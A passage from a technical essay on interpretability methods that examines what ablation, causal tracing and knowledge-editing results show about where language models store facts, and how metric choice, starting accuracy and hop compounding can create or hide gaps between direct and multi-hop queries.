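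The DAS result also needs some caution. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied swaps that copy part of one run's activation into another run. Copying a learned part often changes the output more than copying the entire activation. In one sentiment task on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a single learned direction had three times the effect of the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole moves the output by 1 and the learned direction moves it by 3, the rest must contribute about −2. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, so most of it came from rewarding the search for a large effect.

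This result is about swaps, and the same arithmetic may not hold for ablation. But in either case, a search that rewards large effects will find directions where the model is easy to disturb, whether or not they hold the item of interest. In the date experiment, the ablation hurt date questions 12.6 times as much as it hurt an average of 240 prompts about other things. This is evidence against the idea that DAS had merely found a subspace where ablation damages the model generally. The subspace was important to this task in particular, but it remains unclear whether it carried the dates, some signal that helped later layers use them, or both.

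### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers have had a version of this argument before about weights. If an experiment really finds where a fact is stored, that location should be a good place to change the fact.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, which is roughly the reverse of ablation. They added noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. To edit the fact, they used ROME, which changes some of the weights in one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer.

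The tracing results were almost unrelated to editing success. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in this model, edits were if anything slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening existing facts, in case writing a new fact is a different problem from finding an old one. Over all the variants and editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2 percent of the variation beyond the choice of layer.

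Hase and colleagues write in their introduction about where facts are "stored", but conclude in their discussion that tracing shows where representations carry a fact during a forward pass. The later wording is better, since tracing copies activations and leaves the weights unchanged. It also explains why an edit at layer 6 can work when tracing points to layer 18, because the edit can override what other layers contribute. Tracing may be unstable even as a guide to where a model carries a fact, since *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports different layers for the same fact under different wordings.

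Successful edits are weak evidence of location, too. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, that probes had linked to truthfulness. The best possible edit to those heads made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning all of it did, but the best edits to 16 random heads often worked just as well. When they tried 24 heads one at a time, five were each enough on their own. A particular fact might be less widely accessible than truthfulness, but the study shows why an editing result needs a comparison with edits made elsewhere.

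Later work is more encouraging for localisation. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) argues that methods like causal tracing tend to pick the components that extract a fact and turn it into an answer, because they score each component by its effect on the output. Guo and colleagues looked instead for the MLP layers that add the fact to the model's representation of the subject. For facts about athletes, they trained probes to read each athlete's sport from successive layers and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply.

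Edits confined to those lookup layers held up better when the researchers asked for the old fact in a multiple-choice format or retrained the model on half of the edited facts. Edits guided by the output were more likely to leave the old fact in place and block one way of expressing it. So localisation can help with editing when it finds the retrieval step. An ablation scored only by the model's answers has the same weakness as the output-based methods, because the answers can look the same whether the ablation stopped the model from retrieving the fact or stopped the retrieved fact from reaching the output.

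Tracing and a direct search for the best place to edit can also agree. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that write text by filling in blanks in any order, both methods identified early and middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. This doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who accept that tracing helped to identify that general region. Their negative result is about using tracing to pick the right layer for an individual fact.

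None of these studies has an independent record of which weights encode the fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, created one by training models with one billion and seven billion parameters on the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into groups, and training on each group's details could update only a randomly chosen 5 percent of the eligible weights. They then applied existing methods for making a model forget, and checked whether the methods changed the weights that had been trained on the details to be forgotten.

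On email addresses in the smaller model, the strongest existing method suppressed the answers nearly as well as a method that had been told the true location. Yet it was barely better than chance at targeting the relevant weights, scoring 0.515 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The informed method scored 0.915. When Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on details about other people, fewer of the forgotten email addresses came back after the informed method than after any of the others. (For numerical details such as phone numbers, the best existing method resisted this attack equally well.)

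The experiment forces facts into scattered weights, and ordinary training may spread them differently. But it shows that researchers can make a model stop giving an answer with changes that barely distinguish the weights that encode it from the rest. A lost answer is therefore poor evidence about which weights store a fact, and even poorer when researchers have changed only the activations.

Where a fact is stored may not be the most useful thing to know if the goal is only to control a model. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) tried to forecast how interventions of increasing strength would affect particular facts. Trying a weak intervention first helped much more than knowing where a fact appeared to be located, which added little.

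### What the damage does establish

Ablation damage is still causal evidence, which a probe alone can't provide. If removing a subspace ruins an answer, and removing equally large random parts doesn't, then something the model needed passed through that subspace during the intervention. This result isn't guaranteed in advance. He and Wu trained two further workspace models in which one module could read every record. Both had a working broadcast channel and answered every question, but zeroing the broadcast changed none of their 2,048 answers. The damage in AFGW rules out an idle channel of this kind.

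I think this reply is right, and it is enough to support Gurnee and colleagues' more careful claim that the J-space carries intermediate content. It doesn't support calling the subspace a store. Defining a fact as stored wherever the model needs it doesn't justify the word either, because with AFGW's workspace off, the model still answers correctly when asked where Bill is and fails only when asked about the football he is holding. By that definition, Bill's location would be stored in the workspace for the football question but outside it for the question about Bill.

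The phrase "while the intervention was in force" also matters, because a model can use a workspace that it can largely do without. In two more models, He and Wu added a second route between the memories and switched the workspace off during half of the training examples, so that the models learned to manage without it. The models then lost only 22 and 6 answers out of 512 when the workspace was zeroed, but 96 and 84 when its contents were replaced with those from another prompt. The three-answer transplant produced 76 and 134 new hybrid answers, which showed that both models were still using the workspace, something that zeroing alone would have largely missed.

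## Does the gap depend on the metric or on starting accuracy?

The size of an ablation gap, and sometimes its direction, depends on how researchers score the answers. Composed queries also tend to start with lower accuracy than direct ones, so they may fail first under an ablation that weakens every answer equally.

### Five measures

Accuracy is the share of queries for which the model's top answer is correct. Probability is the share of the output distribution that the correct answer receives, and log-probability is its natural logarithm. Logit difference is the correct answer's logit minus a rival's, which equals the margin when the rival is the strongest one. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the ablation shifts the whole distribution:

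KL = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the intact and ablated models give to token x, and the sum runs over the vocabulary.

| Measure | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Any damage that leaves the top answer in place |
| Probability | Damage to answers that were nearly certain or already nearly ruled out |
| Log-probability | Damage to answers that were nearly certain |
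| Logit difference | A third answer overtaking both, if the researcher fixed the rival in advance |
| KL divergence | Whether the answer got worse or better |

The logit difference between the correct answer and a fixed rival can miss a change in the model's answer. Suppose "Paris" has a logit of 9, "Rome" 5 and "a" 4, and an ablation changes these to 6, 2 and 7. The difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is still 4, but the model now answers "a". The margin over the strongest rival falls from 4 to −1.

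KL divergence has a different weakness. It would not have distinguished the improved scores in some of the *JLence* experiments from declines.

### A worked example

If a model had only two candidate answers, the margin m would determine the probability of the correct one:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Suppose an ablation lowers a direct query's margin from 4 to 1 and a composed query's margin from 1 to −1.

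| Measure | Direct query | Composed query | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Falls by 3 | Falls by 2 | Direct |
| Probability | 0.98 to 0.73 | 0.73 to 0.27 | Composed |
| Log-probability | Falls by 0.30 | Falls by 1.00 | Composed |
| Top answer | Stays correct | Becomes wrong | Composed |
| KL divergence | 0.24 | 0.46 | Composed |

The measures disagree because the curve from margin to probability is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and about 0.018 at a margin of 4. The direct query loses much of its margin where the curve is almost flat, while the composed query loses its margin where the curve is steepest. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give a similar example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, where adding 2 to a logit can raise the answer's probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on where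 it started.

Probability can also understate severe damage. Suppose a composed query starts at a margin of −3, so the model already gets it wrong, and the ablation lowers the margin to −8. The probability falls from 0.047 to 0.0003, a loss of less than five percentage points. The same ablation lowers a direct query's margin from 1.5 to 0.5, and its probability falls from 0.82 to 0.62. The direct query loses about four times as much probability, although the composed query loses five times as much margin. Accuracy doesn't change, because the model gets the composed query wrong and the direct query right both before and after the ablation. Log-probability does reflect the difference here, falling by 4.95 for the composed query and 0.27 for the direct one.

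In a real model, thousands of tokens share the probability, so the margin alone doesn't determine the correct answer's probability. A margin of 2 gives the correct answer a probability of 0.88 against a single rival, but only 0.27 against twenty equally strong rivals.

Even two versions of the logit difference can give different answers about which query is hurt more. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) swaps subspaces to change which of two names a model gives, and scores each swap by the fractional decrease in logit difference. By that measure, the composed query in the table is hurt more, losing 200 percent of its margin while the direct query loses 75 percent.

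When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because what a component adds to the residual stream shifts the logit difference by roughly the same amount whatever its starting value. That is a good argument for measuring what one component contributes, but it is weaker for an ablation that disrupts the model broadly. If the ablation flattens the output and halves every logit difference, a difference of 4 falls by 2 and a difference of 1 falls by only 0.5. Direct queries then seem to suffer more simply because their logit differences were larger to begin with.

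### Metrics in earlier experiments

Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the choice of metric can change where a fact appears to be processed. An influential earlier study had proposed that models recall facts at the subject's last token. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", replaced the subject with a similar one such as the Colosseum, and then restored the original MLP outputs five layers at a time.

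Restoring the last subject token had 4.33 times as much total effect as restoring the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as much when measured by logit difference. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the subject with random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so which tokens mattered more depended on the metric.

The researchers also found a floor effect when they measured probability. In GPT-2 small, two attention heads reduce the model's preference for the correct name in sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". When the researchers corrupted the sentence, the average probability of the correct name fell to 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. They counted a head as detected only if its effect was below about −0.027, and one of the two heads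 scored −0.022. After a stronger corruption, which left a probability of 0.0005, they could detect neither head using probability but still detected both using logit difference.

Zhang and Nanda recommended logit difference and advised against probability. Heimersheim and Nanda's 2024 guidance is less strict. They suggest computing many measures, since each takes little compute, and including at least one that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits. They warn that accuracy can make one of many contributors look decisive because that contributor happened to push the answer over the threshold. They still see a use for accuracy in confirming a finished hypothesis, since people often care about whether the model gets the question right.

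### Gaps that a change of scale can remove

Psychologists ran into this problem decades earlier. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment that tests memory after 5 and 20 seconds under two conditions. The chance of a correct response falls further in one condition, but that doesn't necessarily mean people lose information from memory faster there, because nobody knows exactly how the information left in memory relates to the chance of a correct response. Loftus drew four plausible curves for this relationship. The difference in forgetting remained with two of them, vanished with another, and reversed with the last.

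An ablation gap is what statisticians call an interaction, because the effect of ablation depends on the query type. In the invented example from earlier, accuracy fell from 95 to 90 percent on direct queries and from 80 to 50 percent on composed queries, so the gap was 25 points, with composed queries losing more. If we instead measure the average number of questions per mistake, direct queries fall from 20 to 10 and composed queries from 5 to 2. Both scales rank the four results in the same order, but on the second scale direct queries lose more (10 against 3).

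An order-preserving, or monotone, change of scale can stretch any part of the scale and squeeze any other. Whether a gap survives all such changes depends on how the two drops overlap:

| Pattern | Direct | Composed | Does the larger composed loss survive every monotone rescaling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges | 95 → 90 | 80 → 50 | No |
| Partly overlapping ranges | 95 → 70 | 80 → 50 | No |
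| Direct range inside composed range | 85 → 70 | 90 → 50 | Yes |
| Opposite directions | 90 → 93 | 80 → 50 | Yes |
| Same starting score | 90 → 80 | 90 → 50 | Yes, if the starting scores really are equal |
| No change in direct score | 90 → 90 | 80 → 50 | Yes, if the direct score really did not change |

When one range lies inside the other, stretching the smaller drop also stretches the larger one, so the larger drop stays larger. In the third row, composed queries do better than direct ones before the ablation and worse after it. Loftus calls such patterns crossover interactions because the two lines cross on a graph. They will be rare in practice because composed queries usually start lower.

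The last two rows depend on an exact equality, which ordinary significance tests can't establish. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) therefore class them as borderline. They also checked 66 significant interactions from one year of a psychology journal and found only four that rescaling clearly could not remove.

*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) offers a quick check: in a two-by-two design, the smallest of the three effects is always uninterpretable. In the invented example, the two drops add up to 35 points, the differences between the query types (15 before ablation and 40 after) add up to 55, and the gap is 25. The gap is the smallest of the three, so some change of scale can remove it.

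Researchers can read a language model's logits directly, whereas a psychologist can only guess at the curve that relates memory to response, and Loftus notes that knowing the curve is S-shaped doesn't help. But the logit margin may not be the right scale either if the question is how much of the bridge entity's representation survived, because doubling what is left of "spider" need not double the margin for "8".

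A larger experiment can sometimes rule out every scale at once, even if no lines cross. The numbers below come from an example by Loftus, relabelled as accuracies under ablation:

| | Intact | Medium ablation | Heavy ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hop | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Two hops | 65% | 50% | 45% |
| Three hops | 55% | 35% | 10% |

Suppose that, on some scale for accuracy, the drops from extra hops and from ablation add up. One-hop queries under medium ablation (70) score higher than two-hop queries without ablation (65), so the second hop must cause a larger drop than medium ablation. Two-hop queries under heavy ablation (45) score higher than three-hop queries under medium ablation (35), so the third hop must cause a larger drop than going from medium to heavy ablation. Together, the two extra hops must therefore cause a larger drop than heavy ablation, and one-hop queries under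 heavy ablation should score higher than three-hop queries without ablation. They score lower (50 against 55), so no such scale exists.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* already uses three ablation strengths. Adding one-hop and three-hop versions of its prompts would make this test possible, although the test relies on rankings that could easily change by chance in small samples.

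### Thin margins, ceilings and floors

A composed query has two steps that can each fail, which is one reason its accuracy tends to start lower. Lower accuracy usually comes with thinner margins, and these alone can produce a gap. Suppose margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 for both query types, and an ablation takes 2 logits off every margin:

| | Direct queries | Composed queries |
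|---|---|---|
| Average margin before ablation | 4 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy before ablation | 97.7% | 77.3% |
| Accuracy after ablation | 84.1% | 40.1% |
| Drop | 13.6 points | 37.2 points |

The gap is 23.6 points, even though the ablation lowered every query's margin by 2. More of the composed queries started with a margin between 0 and 2, so more of them crossed the threshold.

Equal starting accuracy doesn't solve the problem if both scores are near the ceiling. If every direct query has a margin of 6 logits and every composed query a margin of 2, both types start at 100 percent. An ablation that takes 3 logits off each margin leaves direct accuracy at 100 percent and reduces composed accuracy to zero. According to the table of patterns, this gap should remain under any change of scale, yet both types lost the same amount of margin. The rule fails here because accuracy is the same for every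 positive margin, and Loftus assumes that no score is exactly 0 or 100 percent.

In Gurnee and colleagues' two-hop test, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from near the maximum to near zero, so the loss would look large on any scale. But the near-perfect starting accuracy doesn't show how large the margins were. If a test showed that the matched hops survive the ablation, the next step would be to check whether they started with larger margins. The comparison with ordinary text has the same weakness, because the model predicts many tokens there by a wide margin.

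He and Wu's small workspace model also started with near-perfect accuracy. Its gap would disappear only on a scale that treated a drop from 99 to 97 percent as about as large as a drop from 98 to 24, which isn't plausible. The scores don't show whether the local answers had much larger margins, but this uncertainty doesn't affect the transplant results.

Ceiling effects also make it hard to show that an ablation did not harm direct recall. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn that tests have little power to detect small differences when scores are at the ceiling or at chance. If a model answers 50 out of 50 direct queries correctly after an ablation, its true failure rate could be as high as about 6 percent.

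An ablation can't lower accuracy much if the intact model is already near the floor. *H-Probes* includes a task on which the intact model got only 2 of 83 questions right. Both the targeted and the random ablation brought the score to zero, and the paper treats the result as uninterpretable. Multiple-choice tests have a higher floor because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If an intact model scores 85 percent on questions with four options, guessing alone would score 25 percent, which is about 29 percent of the intact score.

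### Keeping only the questions the model first got right

Researchers often discard questions that the intact model got wrong, since an ablation can't break an answer that was already wrong. Both query types then start at 100 percent accuracy, but the remaining composed queries still have smaller margins on average. In the bell-curve example, the same loss of 2 logits breaks 13.9 percent of the initially correct direct answers and 48.1 percent of the initially correct composed ones. Filtering widens the gap from 23.6 to 34.2 percentage points.

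The filter also hides improvements. A disturbance of any kind will tip some close calls from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, but a filtered test counts only the first kind. *H-Probes* shows how much this can matter. On 82 questions about the common ancestor of two items in a hierarchy, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model first got 33 right:

| | Targeted ablation | Random ablation |
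|---|---|---|
| First-correct answers kept | 17 of 33 | 24 of 33 |
| First-wrong answers corrected | 16 of 49 | 11 of 49 |
| Total correct afterwards | 33 of 82 | 35 of 82 |

On the filtered questions, the random ablation seems to have removed 27 percent of the model's correct answers, but over all 82 questions it raised the score by two. The targeted ablation changed many answers but left the total score unchanged. A set of composed queries, many of which the model only narrowly gets right or wrong, would show more of this turnover than an easy set of direct queries, and filtering would make the difference look like a gap.

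The paper's experiments on the GSM8K maths problems also count only answers that were correct before ablation. They compare the reasoning model with an older chat model of the same size. The ablations remove the directions that probes use to read how a solution's steps depend on one another, and the table gives the resulting drops in percentage points.

| What the ablation removed | Reasoning model (91.0% correct when intact) | Chat model (76.4% correct when intact) |
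|---|---|---|
| A random subspace | 2.75 | 6.23 |
| Depth direction | 3.02 | 18.36 |
| Distance subspace | 5.49 | 33.77 |
| Depth and distance together | 4.40 | 39.02 |

The weaker chat model lost more in every row, including the random one, where its lower starting accuracy can account for the difference. If both models' margins follow bell curves of the same width, a uniform drop in margin that turns 2.75 percent of the reasoning model's correct answers wrong would do the same to about 6 percent of the chat model's, close to the observed 6.23 percent. For the distance subspace, the same calculation predicts that the chat model would lose about 11 percent, but it lost 33.77 percent.

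Starting accuracy therefore leaves about two-thirds of the chat model's loss in that row unexplained. This estimate is rough because the researchers fitted a separate subspace to each model, and removing one may have done more damage than removing the other. The larger loss than under random ablation doesn't resolve this, because removing a random subspace of the same rank may disturb the activation much less. *H-Probes* attributes the chat model's larger losses to a more fragile and concentrated computation, and doesn't conclude that this model represents hierarchy more strongly.

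A drop in accuracy can thus reflect both how fragile the performance was and how much it relied on the subspace. This also applies to comparisons between direct and composed queries in one model.

### Why a harder task can fail first

Neuropsychologists have long debated what they can infer from which abilities a brain injury impairs and which it spares. When a patient fails one task but performs another normally, they call it a single dissociation. An ablation that hurts composed queries but spares direct ones has the same form.

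*Double Dissociation*, by Davies, describes an early warning against reading too much into such a gap. In 1930, Karl Lashley reported that rats had serious trouble with a complex maze after losing more than 15 percent of the cortex, whichever part it was. They could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as 50 percent. Lashley argued that one area can work at different levels of complexity, so damage limits its complex functions before its simple ones. Hans-Lukas Teuber wrote more generally in 1955 that a single dissociation may show only that one task is more vulnerable than the other.

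Shallice (1991), in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, lists "resource differences among tasks" as a possible artifact in this kind of inference. Suppose the direct and composed spider queries rely on the same representation of a spider. The direct query needs 40 percent of that representation's strength to work, and the composed query needs 70 percent. An ablation that leaves 50 percent will break only the composed query, even though there is no separate system for reasoning.

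Teuber's remedy was the double dissociation, in which a second patient, with an injury elsewhere, shows the reverse pattern. In a language model, the equivalent would be a second subspace whose removal hurts direct queries but spares composed ones. Damage to the shared spider representation couldn't produce this reversal, because the direct query always needs less of that representation than the composed query does. A double dissociation is also a crossover, so rescaling the metric can't remove it.

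With matched hops, it may be impossible to find the reverse pattern, in which an ablation hurts direct recall but spares multi-hop recall. If the model answers a composed query by using both hops, breaking either hop should break the composed query too. If the composed query survived, that would suggest the model had memorised the answer or had some other route to it. It may be more practical to look for the reverse pattern in a different task that is equally hard but involves no bridge entity.

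The *JLence* results for Gemma-2-9B look like a double dissociation, but the half about reasoning rests on a difference of only 3.8 percentage points, which could easily be noise.

Even a clear double dissociation doesn't prove that two systems are separate. Davies treats it as evidence and asks which explanation best accounts for it, noting that computational models of the mind have added to the possible explanations. Shallice argues that the artifacts are probably not critical, because in well-studied areas the findings from patients agree with those from people without brain injuries. Work on language models would need similar support from other methods before a single dissociation could count as strong evidence.

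### Fairer comparisons

The most direct way to control for differences in starting accuracy is to pair each composed query with a direct query that has the same margin in the intact model. If both margins start at 2, and the ablation lowers the direct query's margin to 1.5 and the composed query's to −1, then the ablation hurts the composed query more under any metric that is a strictly monotone function of the margin.

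Matching on margin selects unusually easy composed queries and unusually hard direct ones. The easy composed queries may be those that the model has memorised as a single association. Each measured margin also depends partly on the query's exact wording. Suppose the average margin is 4 for direct queries and 1.5 for composed ones, and half of the variation within each group comes from wording. Researchers pick queries of both types with a measured margin of 3. When they reword them, the direct queries will average about 3.5 and the composed ones about 2.25, so the two groups were less closely matched than they appeared. Averaging each margin over several wordings before matching would reduce this error.

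Another option is to find direct queries that are as hard as the composed ones. "The number of legs on a woodlouse is" requires only one association, but a model is less likely to complete it correctly than the same prompt about a spider. Suppose ablation lowers accuracy from 80 to 50 percent on composed queries and from 80 to 52 percent on hard direct queries. The gap is only 2 points, so difficulty is a better explanation than composition. If accuracy on the hard direct queries instead stays near 80 percent, difficulty as measured by accuracy can't explain the gap.

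Hard direct queries ask about different facts from the composed query, and an obscure fact may be hard for reasons unrelated to chaining. Matched hops test the same facts as the composed query but are usually easier. A good experiment would include both kinds of comparison.

Reporting several measures is the easiest remedy, and Heimersheim and Nanda regard agreement between measures as stronger evidence than any one of them alone. But the measures are not independent. In the worked example, four of the five showed a larger loss for the composed query, but all four were functions of the same two margins, so counting them would have overstated how secure the result was. Publishing the margins for every query before and after ablation is more informative, because readers can then see whether the composed queries lost more margin or just started with less.

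## How much of the gap comes from having two steps that can fail?

A composed query has two steps that can fail, so an ablation that slightly weakens recall should lower accuracy more on composed queries than on direct ones. Simple arithmetic shows that this difference should be fairly modest. If composed accuracy collapses while accuracy on the matched hops holds up, something other than ordinary recall failure must be involved.

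### The product rule

Suppose a model gets the first hop right with probability a₁ and the second with probability a₂, that the hops succeed or fail independently, and that the model always combines them when it has both. Then:

composed accuracy = a₁ × a₂

If an ablation lowers accuracy on each hop from 0.98 to 0.90, composed accuracy falls from 0.96 to 0.81. The loss is 15 points, compared with 8 on direct queries, even though the ablation did not affect composition.

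Having two steps that can fail can make the drop in multi-hop accuracy at most twice the drop in single-hop accuracy. If accuracy on each hop falls from a to b, multi-hop accuracy falls by a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), and a + b can't exceed 2. If the ablation damages only one hop, multi-hop accuracy falls by no more than accuracy on that hop.

Real hops are rarely independent. The chain rule accounts for this by multiplying the probability that the first hop succeeds by the probability that the second succeeds given that the first did. *PRISMA* (2026), which describes a system that answers multi-hop questions by searching documents, uses this rule. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) also uses it, to show how small errors build up over many steps.

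If the model always combines hops it knows, a composed query fails only when at least one hop fails. Its failure rate therefore can't exceed the sum of the two hops' failure rates, whether or not the hops fail independently. With both hops at 0.95 accuracy, composed accuracy must be at least 0.90.

### Running the rule backwards

Suppose composed accuracy is 0.05 after an ablation. The product rule can explain this only if the accuracies of the two hops multiply to 0.05, for example if both are about 0.22 (√0.05), or if one is 0.95 and the other is about 0.05. If the hops' errors aren't independent, the hops could be more accurate than this, but their average still couldn't exceed 0.525. So if the matched hops both stay near 0.95, compounding can't explain the collapse.

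We can check this with He and Wu's workspace model, AFGW, because its local questions test the same relations that its composed questions chain together. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 2,048. The predictions for composed questions come from squaring local accuracy. The second group of models had less training.

| Models | Workspace | Local, observed | Composed, predicted | Composed, observed |
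|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four main models | On | 2,027 | 2,006 | 2,006 |
| Four main models | Off | 2,011 | 1,975 | 488 |
| Four less-trained models | On | 1,689 | 1,396 | 1,428 |
| Four less-trained models | Off | 1,671 | 1,366 | 506 |

The product rule works very well with the workspace on but fails badly with it off. For compounding to bring the main models down to 488, local accuracy would have had to fall to about 49 percent, but it stayed at 98 percent.

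We can't do this calculation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because Gurnee and colleagues didn't report scores for the individual hops of the 50 two-hop prompts. If the score on each hop fell to 0.2, compounding alone would lower the two-hop score to 0.04. A drop that large on each hop is plausible, since the same ablation badly hurt performance on TriviaQA.

The protocol's exemption for likely next tokens would also complicate measuring those hops. In "The animal that spins webs is the", the exempt tokens presumably include "spider", but in the composed query they may not. The model could then answer the first hop correctly as a direct query only because the ablation left the "spider" direction in place. Removing that direction in both prompts would make them more comparable, but it would also make it harder for the model to say "spider".

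### The hand-off

Intact models often know both hops and still fail the composed query, so the product rule needs another factor:

composed accuracy = a₁ × a₂ × c

Here c is the chance that the model passes on the first result in a form the second lookup can use. A fall in a₁ or a₂ means the ablation damaged recall, and only a fall in c suggests that the subspace has a role in composition.

Suppose an ablation lowers the accuracy of each hop from 0.98 to 0.95 and the hand-off factor c from 0.90 to 0.50. Composed accuracy, the product of the three factors, then falls from 0.86 to 0.45. We can divide up the loss by taking logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The natural logarithm of composed accuracy falls by 0.65. The two hops together account for 0.06 of that drop, and the hand-off accounts for 0.59, or about 90 percent.

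The hand-off also affects how large a gap compounding should produce. If c stays at 0.5, lowering both hops from 0.98 to 0.90 reduces composed accuracy from 0.48 to 0.405, a loss of 7.5 points, compared with 8 points on direct queries. The loss nearly doubles, as in the first example, only when the model is good at composing to begin with.

The simplest estimate of c is the share of composed queries the model answers correctly, among those whose hops it answers correctly. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, call a stricter version of this share latent composability. In the results from Liu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B failed 420 of 1,029 questions, so the simple estimate of c is 0.59.

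### Models that know both facts and can't combine them

The best reason to treat c as a separate quantity comes from unablated models. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 chains of facts about invented people. For 450 chains, the training data included the composed questions so the models could learn how to combine facts. On the other 243, the models recalled the individual facts perfectly and could often combine them in writing, but they answered the composed questions at chance without written reasoning. In the formula, this means a₁ and a₂ are close to 1, while c is close to 0.

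One possible cause is that the model stores the second fact in an earlier layer than the first, so it finds the bridge entity too late to look up the second fact. Balesni and colleagues therefore trained the first hops into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second hops into higher ones, but this didn't help. They also rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity internally, which didn't help either. However, the model didn't learn to do this for new bridge entities, so we can't tell from this experiment whether representing them would have been enough.

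They found exceptions to the failure:

| Where the two facts came from | Composed accuracy without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Separate training documents, both facts invented | Chance |
| The same training document | Above zero |
| The prompt, among ten unrelated chains | Above zero |
| One invented fact, one learned in pretraining | About 20% |

The same-document result is the least convincing, because training on both facts together can make the model associate Russ directly with his spouse's birthplace. The last row is much stronger evidence. For example, the models learned that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala and could already recall who created Scala, but no document linked the person to the creator. Accuracy was above 99 percent on the first hops and about 65 percent on the second, so c was roughly 0.20 / (0.99 × 0.65), or 0.31.

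Balesni and colleagues suspect that models learn to represent the bridge entity in a form that works for output but can't easily be used to look up another fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* found a mismatch of this kind in small transformers trained on symbolic facts. The models had formed the bridge entity by the fifth of eight layers, but they still failed whenever the second fact had never been part of a composed question in training. For single facts, the upper layers only had to convert a finished answer into output, so they hadn't learned to start a new lookup from an entity. Training those layers to do so substantially improved the answers to composed questions.

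The hand-off can also get worse while recall stays the same. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained small models whose accuracy on new composed questions rose and then fell. The decline occurred in the second hop, even though the models could still recall both facts.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models reached 97 percent accuracy on single facts but about 1 percent on two-hop questions. Adding composed statements about some of the people to the training data raised two-hop accuracy for those people to as much as 76 percent. For everyone else, it stayed at 1 or 2 percent in all nine formats the researchers tried. They suggest that the models had learned associations about particular people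 rather than a general way to compose facts. If so, even the 76 percent may not depend much on passing the result of the first step to the second.

Newer and larger models do better, but c is still well below 1. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning turned off, using only chains whose individual facts each model knew. The models correctly answered 37 to 64 percent of two-hop questions from memory, and all of them when the prompt supplied the facts under invented names. No model correctly answered more than 12 percent of four-hop questions from memory. If each hand-off succeeded independently at the best model's two-hop rate of 64 percent, a four-hop chain, which has three hand-offs, would succeed 26 percent of the time, so longer chains seem to lose more than a constant c predicts.

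Having the facts in the prompt doesn't always help this much. Given a list of links in a random graph, the same models could nearly always name a neighbour of a given node but could name a node two links away only 9 to 40 percent of the time. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of up to eight billion parameters on a trillion tokens and gave them a two-hop question stated in seven short sentences. The best model scored about 50 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. An estimate of c therefore applies only to the kind of question used to make it.

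### What distorts the estimate

Dividing composed accuracy by the product of the two hop accuracies gives a misleading c if the hops tend to fail together. Suppose that after an ablation each hop is at 0.70 and composed accuracy is 0.40:

| How the hop failures are related | Share of queries with both hops right | Estimated c |
|---|---|---|
| They fall on the same queries | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Independent | 0.49 | 0.82 |
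| They overlap as little as possible | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The same three averages could therefore come from a model with a seriously damaged hand-off or from one with a perfect hand-off. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by counting query by query. Using averages instead can put the estimate of c, which is a probability, above 1. For one of the less-trained AFGW models, the product rule predicted 303 correct composed answers and the model gave 332, so the estimate is 1.10.

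Guessing makes c look too high, and it matters most when c is low. For the less-trained AFGW models with the workspace off, 506 / 1,366 gives a c of 0.37. But these questions have four possible answers, and 506 out of 2,048 is 24.7 percent, about what guessing would give. The true c is probably close to zero. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know, with success rate g, we can estimate how often it knew the answer:

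share known = (observed accuracy − g) / (1 − g)

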